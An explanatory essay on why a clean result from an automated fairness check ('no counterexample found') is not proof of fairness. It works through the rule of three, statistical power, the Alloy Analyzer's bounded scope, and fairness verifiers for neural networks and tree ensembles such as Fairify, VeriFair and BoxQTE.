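# Overtrust in automated fairness checks: why "no counterexample found" is not proof of fairness

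## What a negative result from a fairness check can and cannot show

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A fairness check tests such software for unequal treatment by sex, race, age or another protected attribute. Some checks feed the software pairs of made-up applicants and compare the answers. Others compare approval rates or error rates across groups. Many of these checks are automated, and many end in a negative result, meaning that the program reported no unfairness. How strongly that result supports a claim of fairness depends on what the program checked and how thoroughly, but the last line of its output rarely includes those details.

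Suppose a bank that handles 200,000 loan applications a year checks its new lending tool for fairness. The checker generates 1,000 random pairs of applicants, each pair alike except for sex, and the tool gives both members of every pair the same decision. The checker reports "no counterexample found", and a manager approves the tool for use, writing "tool shown to be fair" on the form. The report is accurate, but matching decisions on 1,000 pairs don't show that the tool is fair.

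### Claims about every case

In the note, the manager claims that no two applicants who differ only in sex get different decisions. Because the claim covers all applicants, one such pair with different decisions, called a counterexample, is enough to refute it. Even a thousand pairs with matching decisions don't prove it, because the next pair checked might be a counterexample.

Programmers have long known that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. Dijkstra made this point in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) with the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A loan application with ten fields and twenty possible entries in each has about ten trillion versions, and a fairness checker that tried a thousand a second would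 need some 325 years to try them all.

What counts as a counterexample depends on what "fair" means. Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people get the same outcome. Dwork and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their version needs a distance d(x, x′) that measures how unlike two applicants are for the purpose at hand, and it requires the two outputs to be close whenever the applicants are: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for every pair, with L a fixed constant. Agreeing on the distance is hard, so many checkers take a shortcut, which is to flip the applicant's sex or race and hold everything else fixed. If a woman with an income of $40,000 and no missed payments gets a refusal, and a man with the identical record gets the loan, that pair is a counterexample. (The shortcut has a hole in it. A postcode or an occupation can carry much of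 the same information, and flipping one box on the form leaves those in place.)

Group fairness requires rates of selection or error to be close across groups. Suppose the tool approves 60% of men and 45% of women. The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is 45/60 = 0.75. US guidance treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign (the four-fifths rule). Because group fairness is a claim about rates, a counterexample has to be a whole group rather than a single applicant, and a checker with data on only some of the group's members has to estimate its rate.

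A tool can pass one kind of check and fail the other. Dwork and colleagues prove that their individual condition guarantees equal selection rates only when the two groups have nearly the same mix of applicants, as measured by the distance. If the women who apply have lower incomes on average, a tool that treats every matched pair alike can still refuse far more women. A biased tool can also have matching overall rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel. "No unfairness found" therefore means little without the definition of fairness that the checker used.

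### Four ways to find nothing

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes auditing from verification. Auditing means searching for a witness, which is a pair or region of inputs, or a subgroup, that violates the chosen criterion. Verification means proving that no witness exists within a stated domain. Either can end with the message "no counterexample found", and in practice four different processes produce that message.

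The bank's checker tested a random sample of cases. A run that finds no differences shows that they are probably rarer than some figure among cases like the ones sampled, but it can't show that they never occur. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), sampling cannot guarantee individual fairness for all pairs even in principle. Unless the sample contains every pair, a tool could behave perfectly on the sampled pairs and still be unfair on others.

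If a checker tries every case within fixed bounds, a clean result is a proof for those cases. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, which discusses Dijkstra's remark, gives the example of a date function. Someone who tests it on every day within 10,000 years of today has proved it correct for those days. The Alloy Analyzer, a design checker that reports "no counterexample found", also searches within bounds. The result shows nothing about cases outside them. A lending tool that passes on every possible application up to $50,000 could still treat men and women differently at $60,000.

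A complete proof of fairness covers every input in its domain, including the ones nobody tried. Dijkstra avoided 10,000 years of testing a multiplier by reasoning from its internal structure, and some fairness verifiers do the same for trained models. No stronger result is available, but a proof still depends on what people put into it. For group fairness, that includes a population model, which is a mathematical description of who applies. The University of Pennsylvania's *Fairness Verification* (2024), a set of lecture slides, works through a hiring rule that uses college rank and years of experience, with an assumed bell curve for each. If the real applicants don't follow those curves, the proof is correct only for a different population. Computation is also a constraint, and Vidal and Ferry note that methods that produce certificates typically run into limits on model size.

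Finally, the search may have run out of time, in which case the result should be "unknown". The verifier in the Pennsylvania slides can answer true, false or uncertain, and it is guaranteed to reach true or false only if fairness does not "just barely" hold. Audits that query a live system have the same problem. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports that they need many samples when the true disparity is close to the tolerated level, and may not reach a verdict with any realistic number of samples. Systems near the legal limit are also the ones regulators most want an answer about. If a tool can display only "counterexample found" or "none found", a timeout appears as "none found". A reader can then conclude only that the part already searched contains no counterexample, and only if somebody logged which part that was.

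### The rule of three

For random sampling there is a simple way to put a number on what remains open. Suppose a fraction r of all pairs would get different decisions. One random pair then looks fine with probability 1 − r, and n independent pairs all look fine with probability (1 − r)^n. Set that equal to 5% and solve:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a fairness check finds no failures in n independent random trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples.

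The statistician Hanley published the rule for medical use in 1983. Surgeons were later reporting runs of keyhole operations with no deaths, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged them to apply the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They took published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel and calculated how high the risk could still have been. Depending on the series, it could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100.

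For the bank, n is 1,000, so the ceiling is 0.3%. Among 200,000 applicants a year, that is up to 600 people whose decision would change with their sex. The true number may well be zero, but a manager might still hesitate to sign a form that read "probably no more than 600 people a year". Lowering the ceiling to one applicant in 200,000 would require 600,000 random pairs. It would take less computation to rerun all 200,000 real applications with the sex flipped, which would settle the question for that year's applicants.

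The rule assumes independent draws from the population that matters, and both assumptions fail easily. A generator that fills in each field at random will produce nineteen-year-olds with thirty years of employment, and a low failure rate among impossible applicants is weak evidence about real ones. The draws may also not be independent. Suppose the checker builds its 1,000 pairs from 50 real files, with twenty small variations on each. Variations on one file tend to pass or fail together, so in the worst case the sample is worth 50 draws and the ceiling is 6%. The ceiling is also higher for small groups. If only 20 of the 1,000 pairs involve applicants over seventy, the ceiling for that group is about 15%. Finally, a sample taken in January doesn't cover a version of the tool retrained after that.

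### "No significant difference"

A group fairness check that finds no problem usually reports "no statistically significant difference." A difference is statistically significant if one at least that large would rarely occur when no real difference exists, by convention less than 5% of the time. This threshold limits false alarms but not misses. The chance of a miss depends on the check's detection power, which is the probability that it would find unfairness if it were there, and that probability can be very low.

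*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. It found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

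Fairness checks have the least data on small groups, especially where several attributes intersect (older women from one ethnic minority, say). *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "no-power" zone, where a group is too small for any disparity to reach significance. If a system rejects 90% of everybody, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the paper's test can detect a disadvantage. The system could therefore reject every member of a group of 34 and the test would not flag it. This is roughly because, without discrimination, 34 rejections in a row have a probability of 0.9^34, or nearly 3%, and a two-sided test at the 5% level allows only 2.5% in each direction.

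Some fairness tests are designed to avoid false accusations, even if that means missing real violations. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish these tests, which certify a violation, from screening tests, which are designed to avoid missing one. Their certification test assumes that the disparity is within a tolerated limit unless there is strong evidence otherwise. With large samples, it flags a disparity exactly at the limit 5% of the time, so it will usually miss one that is barely over the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and the test gives a lower bound of 2 points for the disparity. The data then support a real disparity but leave open whether it exceeds the limit. An auditor could truthfully report "no violation certified", and many readers would take that to mean "no disparity".

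Veterinary science has a more useful approach, because vets regularly have to show that a disease is absent. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review methods for showing that cattle are free of an infection. Investigators start by assuming that the infection is present at or above a chosen low level, called the design prevalence, and then need enough negative tests to make that assumption implausible. Before testing, they define what counts as a case, the population and the time period, and they set the design prevalence. Most of this carries over easily to a fairness check, where somebody has to decide in advance how much unfairness the check must be able to detect.

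### What to believe after a clean result

The rule of three leaves out whatever people knew before the check. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that this matters: a 95% ceiling that someone chose in order to be cautious can backfire once another person feeds it into a later decision, and it is better to state the prior information openly and use all of it. For a yes-or-no question the calculation is short. Let p be the chance, before the check, that the system is unfair, and let d be the detection power. Then

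P(unfair | none found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If half of 1,000 lending tools are unfair, a weak check with d = 0.2 catches 100 of the 500 unfair tools and passes the other 400, along with all 500 fair ones. Of the 900 tools that pass, 400 are unfair, or 44%. With d = 0.95, only 25 unfair tools pass, and the share falls to 25 in 525, about 5%. Epidemiologists use the complement of the same formula to calculate the probability that a population is free of a disease; *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea* applies it to Danish dairy herds.

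| Chance of unfairness before the check | After a clean result, d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 5% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 17% |

Deciding which row applies takes judgement, but there is some reason not to start with the top one. Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, an early tool that tests software for discrimination. In *Fairness Testing* (2017), they found that discrimination was common even in programs whose designers had made fairness an explicit goal.

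The column is hard to choose because a check's detection power depends on how widespread the unfairness is. For n random pairs, the power is d = 1 − (1 − r)^n, where r is the share of applicants affected. The bank's 1,000 pairs had a 95% chance of exposing a flaw that affects 600 of 200,000 applicants, but only about a 20% chance of exposing one that affects 45. If the manager started at even odds on each flaw, she can now be 95% confident that the larger one is absent but should remain close to undecided about the smaller one.

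Absence of evidence is evidence of absence, and it is stronger when the search is more powerful. A clean result multiplies the odds of unfairness by 1 − d. Altman and Bland's example is consistent with this, despite their title. The formula above assumes that a fair system always passes, but a significance test at the 5% level wrongly flags 5% of fair systems, so 1 − p has to become 0.95(1 − p). Their trial had a power of 5%, which makes 1 − d also 0.95, so the two factors cancel and a negative result leaves the probability unchanged. Someone who began at 50% ends at 50%.

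### Relying on the check

The manager did none of this arithmetic, and few managers would. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself, and to discount information that contradicts it. Suppose a human at the bank used to review fifty files a month, and the manager ends the practice because the checker found nothing. A woman then writes to say she was refused a loan that her brother got on the same income, and the manager dismisses her letter as a misunderstanding. If the lending tool does treat some women worse, the manager has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, such as scrapping a harmless rule because the checker flagged it by mistake.

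Experiments on people and AI models that rely on an automated check measure how common these errors are. A wrong "none found" mostly leads to omission errors, and it creates false assurance, which is confidence that the negative result does not support. These errors are also harder to notice afterwards, because a false alarm identifies a particular pair of applicants to review, while a wrong "none found" gives the manager who signed the form no specific case to check.

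## A design checker that reports "no counterexample found": the Alloy Analyzer

The Alloy Analyzer is a free program that looks for flaws in software designs. When a check turns up nothing, it prints "No counterexample found. Assertion may be valid." The first sentence is the same message the bank's fairness checker gives, and the second adds a caution. Daniel Jackson of MIT created Alloy so designers could test an idea before anyone wrote code. Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, used it to show that Chord, a widely cited protocol for peer-to-peer networks, was incorrect. Alloy works on explicit rules and handles heavy arithmetic poorly, so it can check a written shortlisting policy but is poorly suited to checking a trained model.

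### How a check runs

An Alloy user describes a design as sets of things and the links between them, such as applicants and their scores. The user then writes facts, which are rules assumed to hold in the design, and an assertion, which is a claim that should follow from the facts. The Analyzer tests the assertion by searching for a case that satisfies both the facts and the assertion's negation. Any such case is a counterexample, because it obeys the facts but violates the assertion.

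*Model finding*, a chapter of the online textbook *Practical Alloy*, describes how the Analyzer works. A component called Kodkod creates a true-or-false variable for each possible link ("applicant 2 has score 1") and turns the facts and the negated assertion into one long logical formula. A SAT solver, a general-purpose program for such formulas, then looks for values that make the formula true.

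The formula has to be finite, so every search has a size limit, which Alloy users call the scope. The scope caps the number of items of each kind, and the default cap is three, according to the Alloy documentation's *Commands*. The search will find a counterexample if one exists within the scope, and AlloyTools' *Syntax for check statements* calls it "complete up to scope". Even small scopes contain many cases. Five relations, each linking five items to five others, allow 2^125 arrangements, or about 4 × 10^37. A solver can handle that many because it rules out large batches at once. The cap can't be removed altogether because Alloy's logic is undecidable, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college. This means nobody can build a tool that settles every assertion.

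### A shortlist of three

Suppose an employer shortlists the three highest scorers and breaks ties alphabetically. As an Alloy fact, an applicant makes the shortlist exactly when fewer than three others rank ahead, and ranking ahead means having a higher score, or the same score and an earlier name. The employer claims that equal scores get equal outcomes, which is a simple version of individual fairness:

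```
assert equal_scores_equal_outcomes {
  all a, b : Applicant |
    a.score = b.score implies (a in Shortlist iff b in Shortlist)
}
check equal_scores_equal_outcomes
```

The last line sets no scope, so the Analyzer considers at most three applicants. Nobody in a list that short can have three others ahead, so everybody makes the shortlist and the search finds no counterexample. If the user adds "for 4" to the last line, the Analyzer finds one. Adams has 90 points, Baker has 80, and Chen and Diaz have 70 each. Chen gets the third place and Diaz is left out because ties are broken alphabetically.

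Both results are correct, but the check at three covers only lists so short that the rule never turns anyone away, so an employer with forty applicants learns nothing useful from it. (One repair is to shortlist everyone who has fewer than three higher scorers, which lets both Chen and Diaz through. The check then passes at any scope, since applicants with equal scores always have the same number of people above them.)

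### Why the message reads "may be valid"

The Analyzer's message is more definite when it finds a counterexample. In *Playing a bit with Alloy*, a programmer named Lou tests a claim about file systems and copies the Analyzer's log, which reads "Counterexample found. Assertion is invalid." The difference in wording is appropriate because a counterexample disproves the assertion, while a bounded search that finds none doesn't prove it. AlloyTools describes the Analyzer as a "refuter" rather than a "prover", and SLEBoK's *Alloy Analyzer*, an entry in an online reference on software languages, lists its possible outputs as a counterexample or "assertion may be valid".

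Users can also ask for an example instead of a counterexample, with the "run" command. The bytes.zone blog post *what does expect 1 mean in alloy* quotes the output when there is none: "No instance found. Predicate may be inconsistent". So the wording is cautious whenever a search finds nothing, whether or not the user hoped for that result.

Jackson's team could have had the tool print "Assertion holds", and many users would have preferred that. The message's second sentence is a warning, placed where readers are about to conclude too much. But its wording is the same for a check of three applicants as for a much larger search that ran all night. The log includes the scope (Lou's begins with a line ending "for 5"), but anyone who pastes only the last line into a report leaves it out.

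Experts also strengthen the Analyzer's "may be". HASLab's *An overview of Alloy*, a tutorial from a Portuguese research group, models a computer's recycle bin and checks that every restored file was previously deleted. The check finds no counterexample, "meaning that the assertion is most likely valid". The next sentence limits the result to systems with up to three files, and after a second check with five files, the tutorial calls the property "very likely" valid. The tutorial is surely right about the recycle bin, but going from "may be" to "most likely" requires a belief about where bugs occur, which the Analyzer doesn't test.

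### The small scope hypothesis

The small scope hypothesis is that most bugs have a small counterexample, so searching every small case will find most bugs. This can seem too optimistic. In the forum thread *Larger scope to make sure?*, a learner who had read that three to five items per set are usually enough wrote that this "seems surprisingly low".

There is decent evidence that searching a small scope exposes most bugs. Alloy users who repeated their analyses at several scopes found that a small one would have exposed every bug they discovered. In a study of five web security mechanisms, every bug turned up within two minutes at a scope of eight. But this evidence includes only discovered bugs. A search at a scope of eight would miss a flaw that needed twenty items to appear, so that flaw would not be counted. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenters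 know about every error. In Java programs that handle complex data structures, exhaustive testing on small inputs caught almost all the planted errors, though these may be easier to catch than real mistakes.

There is also reason to expect the hypothesis to hold for programs that do essentially the same thing at every input size. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) considers a five-line routine that searches a list and deletes an entry. It would be very odd if this routine worked on every list of up to 1,007 entries and failed at 1,008. The paper's method proves that if such a program fails at all, it fails on a small input.

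Sometimes a proof can replace the hypothesis. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* outlines a theorem that gives certain formulas a threshold scope, meaning that if no counterexample exists at the threshold, none exists at any size. The shortlisting rule has a threshold of four. If a longer list contains two applicants with equal scores, one shortlisted and the other rejected, then the rejected applicant has at least three people ahead, including the shortlisted one. Deleting everyone except these two and two others ahead of the rejected applicant leaves a list of four. The rejected applicant still has three people ahead, and the shortlisted one has at most two, so the shorter list is also a counterexample. Finding no counterexample at four would therefore have ruled them out for lists of every length.

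The same argument shows how the hypothesis can fail. If the employer shortlists ten people instead of three, the smallest counterexample has eleven applicants, so every check with a scope of one to ten finds no counterexample. The rule behaves differently once there are more applicants than shortlist places. Hiring and benefit rules contain many such thresholds (quotas, minimum group sizes), so a user should at least set the scope above the largest one.

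Long chains of events cause similar trouble. According to *Danger Invariants* (2015), tools that search program code within bounds scale badly when a bug appears only after many passes through a loop. *CDDiff* (2014), which describes an Alloy-based tool for comparing software diagrams, recommends other methods for designs that have no small cases to examine.

### Passing with nothing to check

The Analyzer also finds no counterexample when the facts contradict one another. A counterexample must satisfy the facts and break the assertion, but no case can satisfy contradictory facts, so any assertion passes vacuously. Alloy Apprentice's *Assertion and Counterexample*, a page of online notes, gives an example with impossible facts in which the assertion that a set has fewer than zero members passes.

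Contradictions are easy to write by accident. In the forum thread *No instances of Tree*, a user wanted to stop any tree from being its own descendant but typed `*` where the rule needed `^`. In Alloy, `*` counts each tree among its own descendants, so the rule allowed no trees, and every claim about trees would have passed.

The facts can also be consistent and still exclude the cases that matter. The first draft of HASLab's recycle bin model required a deletion, a restoration or an emptying of the bin at every step. None of these is possible once there are no files, so the draft ruled out any history in which the last file disappears. The tutorial fixes this, then checks a claim about what follows when a user bins every file and empties the bin. A counterexample shows that the claim was badly worded. Under the first draft the same claim would have passed, because the situation it describes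 could never arise. The employer would get the same kind of pass by adding a fact that no two applicants have equal scores.

Settings can also make a search miss what it was meant to check. Practical Alloy's *Commands in detail* shows that a stray pair of braces after an assertion's name makes the Analyzer check an empty claim, which always passes and can give a distracted user "a false sense of confidence". In the same chapter, a command that allows three directories in a file system leaves no room for files and gives no warning. Lecture slides from the University of Minho note that Alloy's ready-made module for ordering items forces every permitted item to exist. If the employer uses it to put the applicants in alphabetical order, a check limited to five applicants covers only lists of exactly five.

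The basic defence is to ask for an example before trusting the absence of a counterexample. Practical Alloy's *Structural modeling* recommends adding an empty "run" command after the final check and looking through several of the cases it produces. If it produces none, either the facts conflict or the scope is too small. AlloyTools documents an "unsat core" feature that, with some solvers, highlights the conflicting lines.

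For the shortlist, though, an empty "run" isn't enough. At a scope of three it would produce plenty of ordinary-looking lists. The employer needs to ask for a case in which the rule could do harm:

```
run { some Applicant - Shortlist } for 3
```

This command searches for a list in which someone is rejected. The Analyzer finds none at scope three but one at scope four, so the check that found no counterexample at scope three never covered a rejection.

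Another test is to confirm that the check can fail. Practical Alloy keeps a flawed version of its file system beside the corrected one. The flawed rules forbid a directory from containing itself but allow two directories to contain each other. The user marks the flawed version as one that should produce a counterexample. If it stops producing one, something is wrong with the check.

### How learners read the result

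No published study appears to have measured what people take "Assertion may be valid" to mean. Researchers have logged students' sessions with the Analyzer, collected more than 90,000 submissions to a teaching website, and run an experiment in which 30 participants fixed bugs and built models, but these studies mostly concern the mistakes people make when they write and repair models. Work on the Analyzer's output has concentrated on making the examples and counterexamples it finds easier to understand, which doesn't help when it finds none. In *Abstract Alloy Instances*, for example, Ringert and Sullivan (2023) use a gradebook whose rules let a student assistant mark their own assignment, and reduce the counterexample to the parts that matter.

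Teachers seem to expect the misreading. A tutorial quiz from Imperial College London asks how Alloy helps verify a model, and one of the wrong answers is to look for counterexamples and conclude that the model is valid if there aren't any. It is not known how many students choose that answer.

### "Passed 100 tests"

Property-based testing tools also look for a counterexample to a claim about all inputs, but they run the actual program on generated inputs. QuickCheck, the Haskell tool that made the method popular, prints "OK, passed 100 tests" when none of them fails. Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, also draws 100 inputs by default, according to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026).

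Unlike Alloy, QuickCheck reports the number of tests passed instead of a verdict. That number is useful because, by the rule of three, 100 independent passes put the failure rate below about 3% for inputs like the ones the tool drew. Suppose a tester runs the shortlisting rule on random lists of four, with whole-number scores from 1 to 100, all equally likely. The two lowest scores tie in about 2% of lists, so 100 tests miss the flaw about 13% of the time (0.98^100). Alloy at a scope of four can't miss it. But random testing can use lists of fifty as easily as lists of four, which helps if the shortlist has ten places.

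The number of tests doesn't show whether they were any good. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) points out that a test can run without errors and still barely test the property, because its assertions are weak. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes property-based tests, whose instructions include checking for tests that use only trivial inputs. If the generator never produced more than three applicants, the shortlisting rule would pass all 100 tests, or a million, without rejecting anyone.

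## Tools that search for or rule out unfair treatment in trained models

A neural network makes a loan decision by multiplying and adding hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. It contains no written rule of the kind the Alloy Analyzer checks. Since 2017, researchers have built fairness checkers for such models. Some run the model on made-up people and count the decisions that change, while others try to prove that no decision can change. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that attempts such proofs for trained neural networks. The tool grew out of several years of work on easier versions of the problem.

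### Random tests and population models

Themis, a 2017 testing tool, generates random people from a description of the valid inputs, changes only the attribute under test, and counts how often the decision changes. It doesn't require correct answers, because it only checks whether the two decisions match. *Fairness Testing* reports its results for 20 programs that predicted income or credit risk. One was a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender. The rates at which men and women got a given prediction differed by only half a percentage point, but changing only a person's gender flipped the prediction for 11% of people. Changing race flipped it for 38%.

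Several other programs showed almost no flips, and the paper describes Themis as able to "verify" that such programs don't discriminate. That claim is too strong because, by the rule of three, a random sample supports only an upper bound on the flip rate.

Selection rates across groups depend on who applies, so a tool that checks them needs a model of the population. FairSquare, also from 2017, takes both this model and the decision program as input. As Vidal and Ferry describe it, a constraint solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions) fills the region of accepted applicants with boxes that don't overlap. The total probability of the boxes is a lower bound on a group's acceptance rate, and doing the same for the rejected applicants gives an upper bound. Once the bounds are tight enough, FairSquare can prove or refute fairness for that population. The method is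 slow, and the largest neural networks it could handle had three hidden units.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) present VeriFair, a tool that accepts a small chance of error so that it can check larger models. VeriFair draws people from the population model, runs them through the classifier and keeps sampling until the chance of a wrong verdict falls below a level the user has chosen. Ordinary confidence formulas assume a sample size fixed in advance, so VeriFair uses inequalities that stay valid however long the sampling continues. They used it to check whether a network with about 16 million parameters recognised sketches of dogs from outside the United States as well as American ones. With the error probability set at one in ten billion, VeriFair finished in about ten minutes. The network recognised the non-American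 sketches at only about 59% of the American rate, below the test's 85% threshold.

That one-in-ten-billion error probability covers only bad luck in the sampling. Bastani and colleagues use a hiring rule like the one in the Pennsylvania slides, which gives an offer to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years of experience. Their population model gives men an average of 15 years of experience and women 10. With a standard deviation of five years, 98% of men and 84% of women get offers, so the impact ratio is 0.86 and the rule passes the four-fifths test. If women average eight years instead, their offer rate drops to 73%, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the rule fails. VeriFair would report either result with the same tiny error probability.

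### How Fairify searches a network

Fairify checks individual fairness, so it needs no population model. The user supplies a trained network M, the protected attributes and a range for every input. Fairify then has a constraint solver look for two people, x and x′, who satisfy three conditions:

- x and x′ have the same value for every unprotected attribute
- they differ in the protected attribute
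- M(x) ≠ M(x′)

Fairify poses this query by giving the solver two copies of the network, one for each person. Unlike an Alloy search, this one needs no cap on size, because an applicant has a fixed number of fields. If the search finishes without finding such a pair, that proves none exists within the stated ranges.

These checks are difficult to finish. Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, which makes 2^n combinations for n neurons, or more than a quadrillion for a network of 50. When Biswas and Rajan gave an ordinary solver 30 hours on each of 25 networks, it reached an answer for only one.

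Fairify makes the problem smaller by splitting the input ranges into partitions, such as people in their eighties who work 51 to 60 hours a week, and pruning the network separately for each one. Pruning is possible because many neurons always output zero when the inputs vary so little. For example, suppose a neuron doubles the applicant's years in their current job and subtracts their age. For people in their forties with at most nine years in the job, the result is at most 18 − 40 = −22, so the neuron always outputs zero and Fairify can delete it without changing any decision in that partition. When this calculation is inconclusive, Fairify uses the solver to check whether that one neuron can ever output anything else.

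If the solver still can't answer within 100 seconds, Fairify prunes more aggressively. It runs 1,000 simulated people through the network and deletes neurons that never switched on and whose values suggest they rarely would. A real applicant's data might switch on one of those neurons in the original network, so an answer reached this way applies to the pruned network but not necessarily to the original.

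The solver returns one of three answers for each partition it attempts: "violated", with a counterexample; "certified", if the partition contains no counterexample; or "unknown", if time ran out. The whole network is unfair by this definition if any partition is violated, and it is certified only if every partition is certified.

Fairify checked a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. In about 21 seconds, after pruning 86% of the neurons, it found two records that differed only in race, both describing an 89-year-old who worked 59 hours a week. The network classified them differently. This refutes the claim that race never affects the network's predictions, but it doesn't show how many such applicants a lender would meet.

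### What Fairify found

The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a site where programmers share models, and the rest from earlier research. Biswas and Rajan allowed 30 minutes per network. Adding up their results by dataset gives the following totals.

| Data | Networks | Partitions per network | Partitions tried, all networks | Violated | Certified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
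| Portuguese bank customers | 8 | 510 | 1,559 | 399 | 1,120 | 40 |
| German credit applicants | 5 | 201 | 456 | 228 | 208 | 20 |
| US census | 12 | 16,000 | 1,005 | 524 | 407 | 74 |
| Total | 25 | | 3,020 | 1,151 | 1,735 | 134 |

Fairify certified 57% of the partitions it tried, but it tried only about 1.5% of the roughly 197,000 partitions. On one census network, it tried eight of 16,000 and returned "unknown" for all eight.

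Biswas and Rajan report that 19 of the 25 networks "were verified" within the time limit, meaning that Fairify reached an answer for each one. It found a violation in all 19, but a reader could easily take "verified" as good news. Fairify did not certify any network as a whole. The closest was a German credit network, where Fairify certified 199 of the 201 partitions and found counterexamples in the other two.

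That left six networks unknown. Biswas and Rajan doubled the time limits, made the partitions smaller and found violations in three of them.

### Later tools for networks and trees

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) describes PyFair, a tool that explores a network one path at a time. It runs the network on a real person's data, records which neurons switched on, and uses a solver to find an input that would change which ones do. An existing tester called PyCT does this for one person at a time, varying only the protected attribute. PyFair joins two copies of the network, much as Fairify does, so that it can vary the other attributes too.

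Huang and colleagues tested PyCT on the same 25 networks and found counterexamples in 23, compared with Fairify's original 19. However, PyCT had far more time, and one successful search took ten hours. The 23 included two of the three networks that Fairify had still left unknown after its longer run. So of the six networks that were unknown after 30 minutes in 2022, five turned out to violate the definition, and reading "unknown" as "probably fair" would have been wrong for at least those five. Neither team settled the sixth.

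The same experiments show how much ordinary sampling can miss. Huang and colleagues drew 100 people at random from the data, changed the protected attribute, counted how many decisions flipped, and repeated this 100 times. The flip rate was 0% for four of the bank networks, yet Fairify and PyCT both found counterexamples in all four. These results are compatible because the 10,000 draws, if independent, only put the flip rate among people like the bank's customers below about 0.03%, while the solvers could search anywhere within the input ranges.

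The tools can also disagree. On the German credit network where Fairify found two violated partitions, PyCT tried 1,500 random applicants over more than 14 hours and found no violations. PyFair also found none, although it reportedly explored every branch. Huang and colleagues call the outcome inconclusive and don't explain the conflict with Fairify. One possible reason is that PyFair's search proves fairness only when the solver can represent the network exactly, and the smooth function in the last layer of many of these networks prevents that.

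Huang and colleagues tested whether PyFair could recognise a fair network by making five. They took the German credit networks, replaced the smooth function with a simple threshold, and cut every connection leading out of the protected input, so it was clear from the weights that the attribute had no influence. PyFair certified two of the five within the 30-minute limit, one of them with only two seconds left, and left the other three unknown. Since it struggled to certify networks this small and obviously fair, PyFair is far from being able to certify large ones.

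Many lenders and employers use tree ensembles instead of neural networks for tables of applicant data. These models add up the scores of many small decision trees and are easier to analyse. Each tree sorts applicants by questions such as whether their income is below some figure. Together the questions divide the space of possible applicants into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same score. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use these boxes to measure how much of that space the model treats unfairly. For two boxes with different decisions, their tool BoxQTE works out which applicants in one could land in the other if only the protected attribute changed, then adds up those regions. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the total as it works, so a run that stops early still gives a range instead of "unknown".

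With 50 trees per model, BoxQTE got exact answers in every configuration tested, in a little over two minutes on average. For a model of bank customers, changing age could flip the decision in 8% of the input space. For a model trained on law students' records, the figure was 0.09% (the paper labels the attribute race in one table and age in another). Four testing tools also had an hour each to search the law student model for counterexamples. Two found none, while Themis, which picks people at random, found 75. Those two tools fit a simple decision tree that imitates the model and search the tree instead, which may be why they missed a region this small.

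However, the share of the input space can differ from the share of people, because improbable applicants count as much as typical ones. The 0.09% of the space could contain nobody or a good part of one neighbourhood. The method is also hard to scale, because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

*NNV3* (2026) describes the newest of these tools, a general verifier for neural networks with a fairness module, FairNNV, that returns to checking real records. On census data, FairNNV proved for 87 to 89% of the people tested that changing only the protected attribute would not change the network's decision, taking under a second per person. For a yes-or-no attribute, that check amounts to little more than running the network twice on each record. The proof adds more when the record's other numbers may also vary slightly, because it then covers everyone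 in a small neighbourhood around the record, though not people who fall between neighbourhoods.

### A correct certificate for a rule with an impact ratio of 0.5

BoxQTE produced some complete proofs. For the census model, it proved in under a tenth of a second that changing race alone or gender alone never alters the prediction. Such a quick proof suggests that the trees hardly used those two fields. But census records also have a family relationship field with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a model can ignore the gender field and still separate most married men from most married women.

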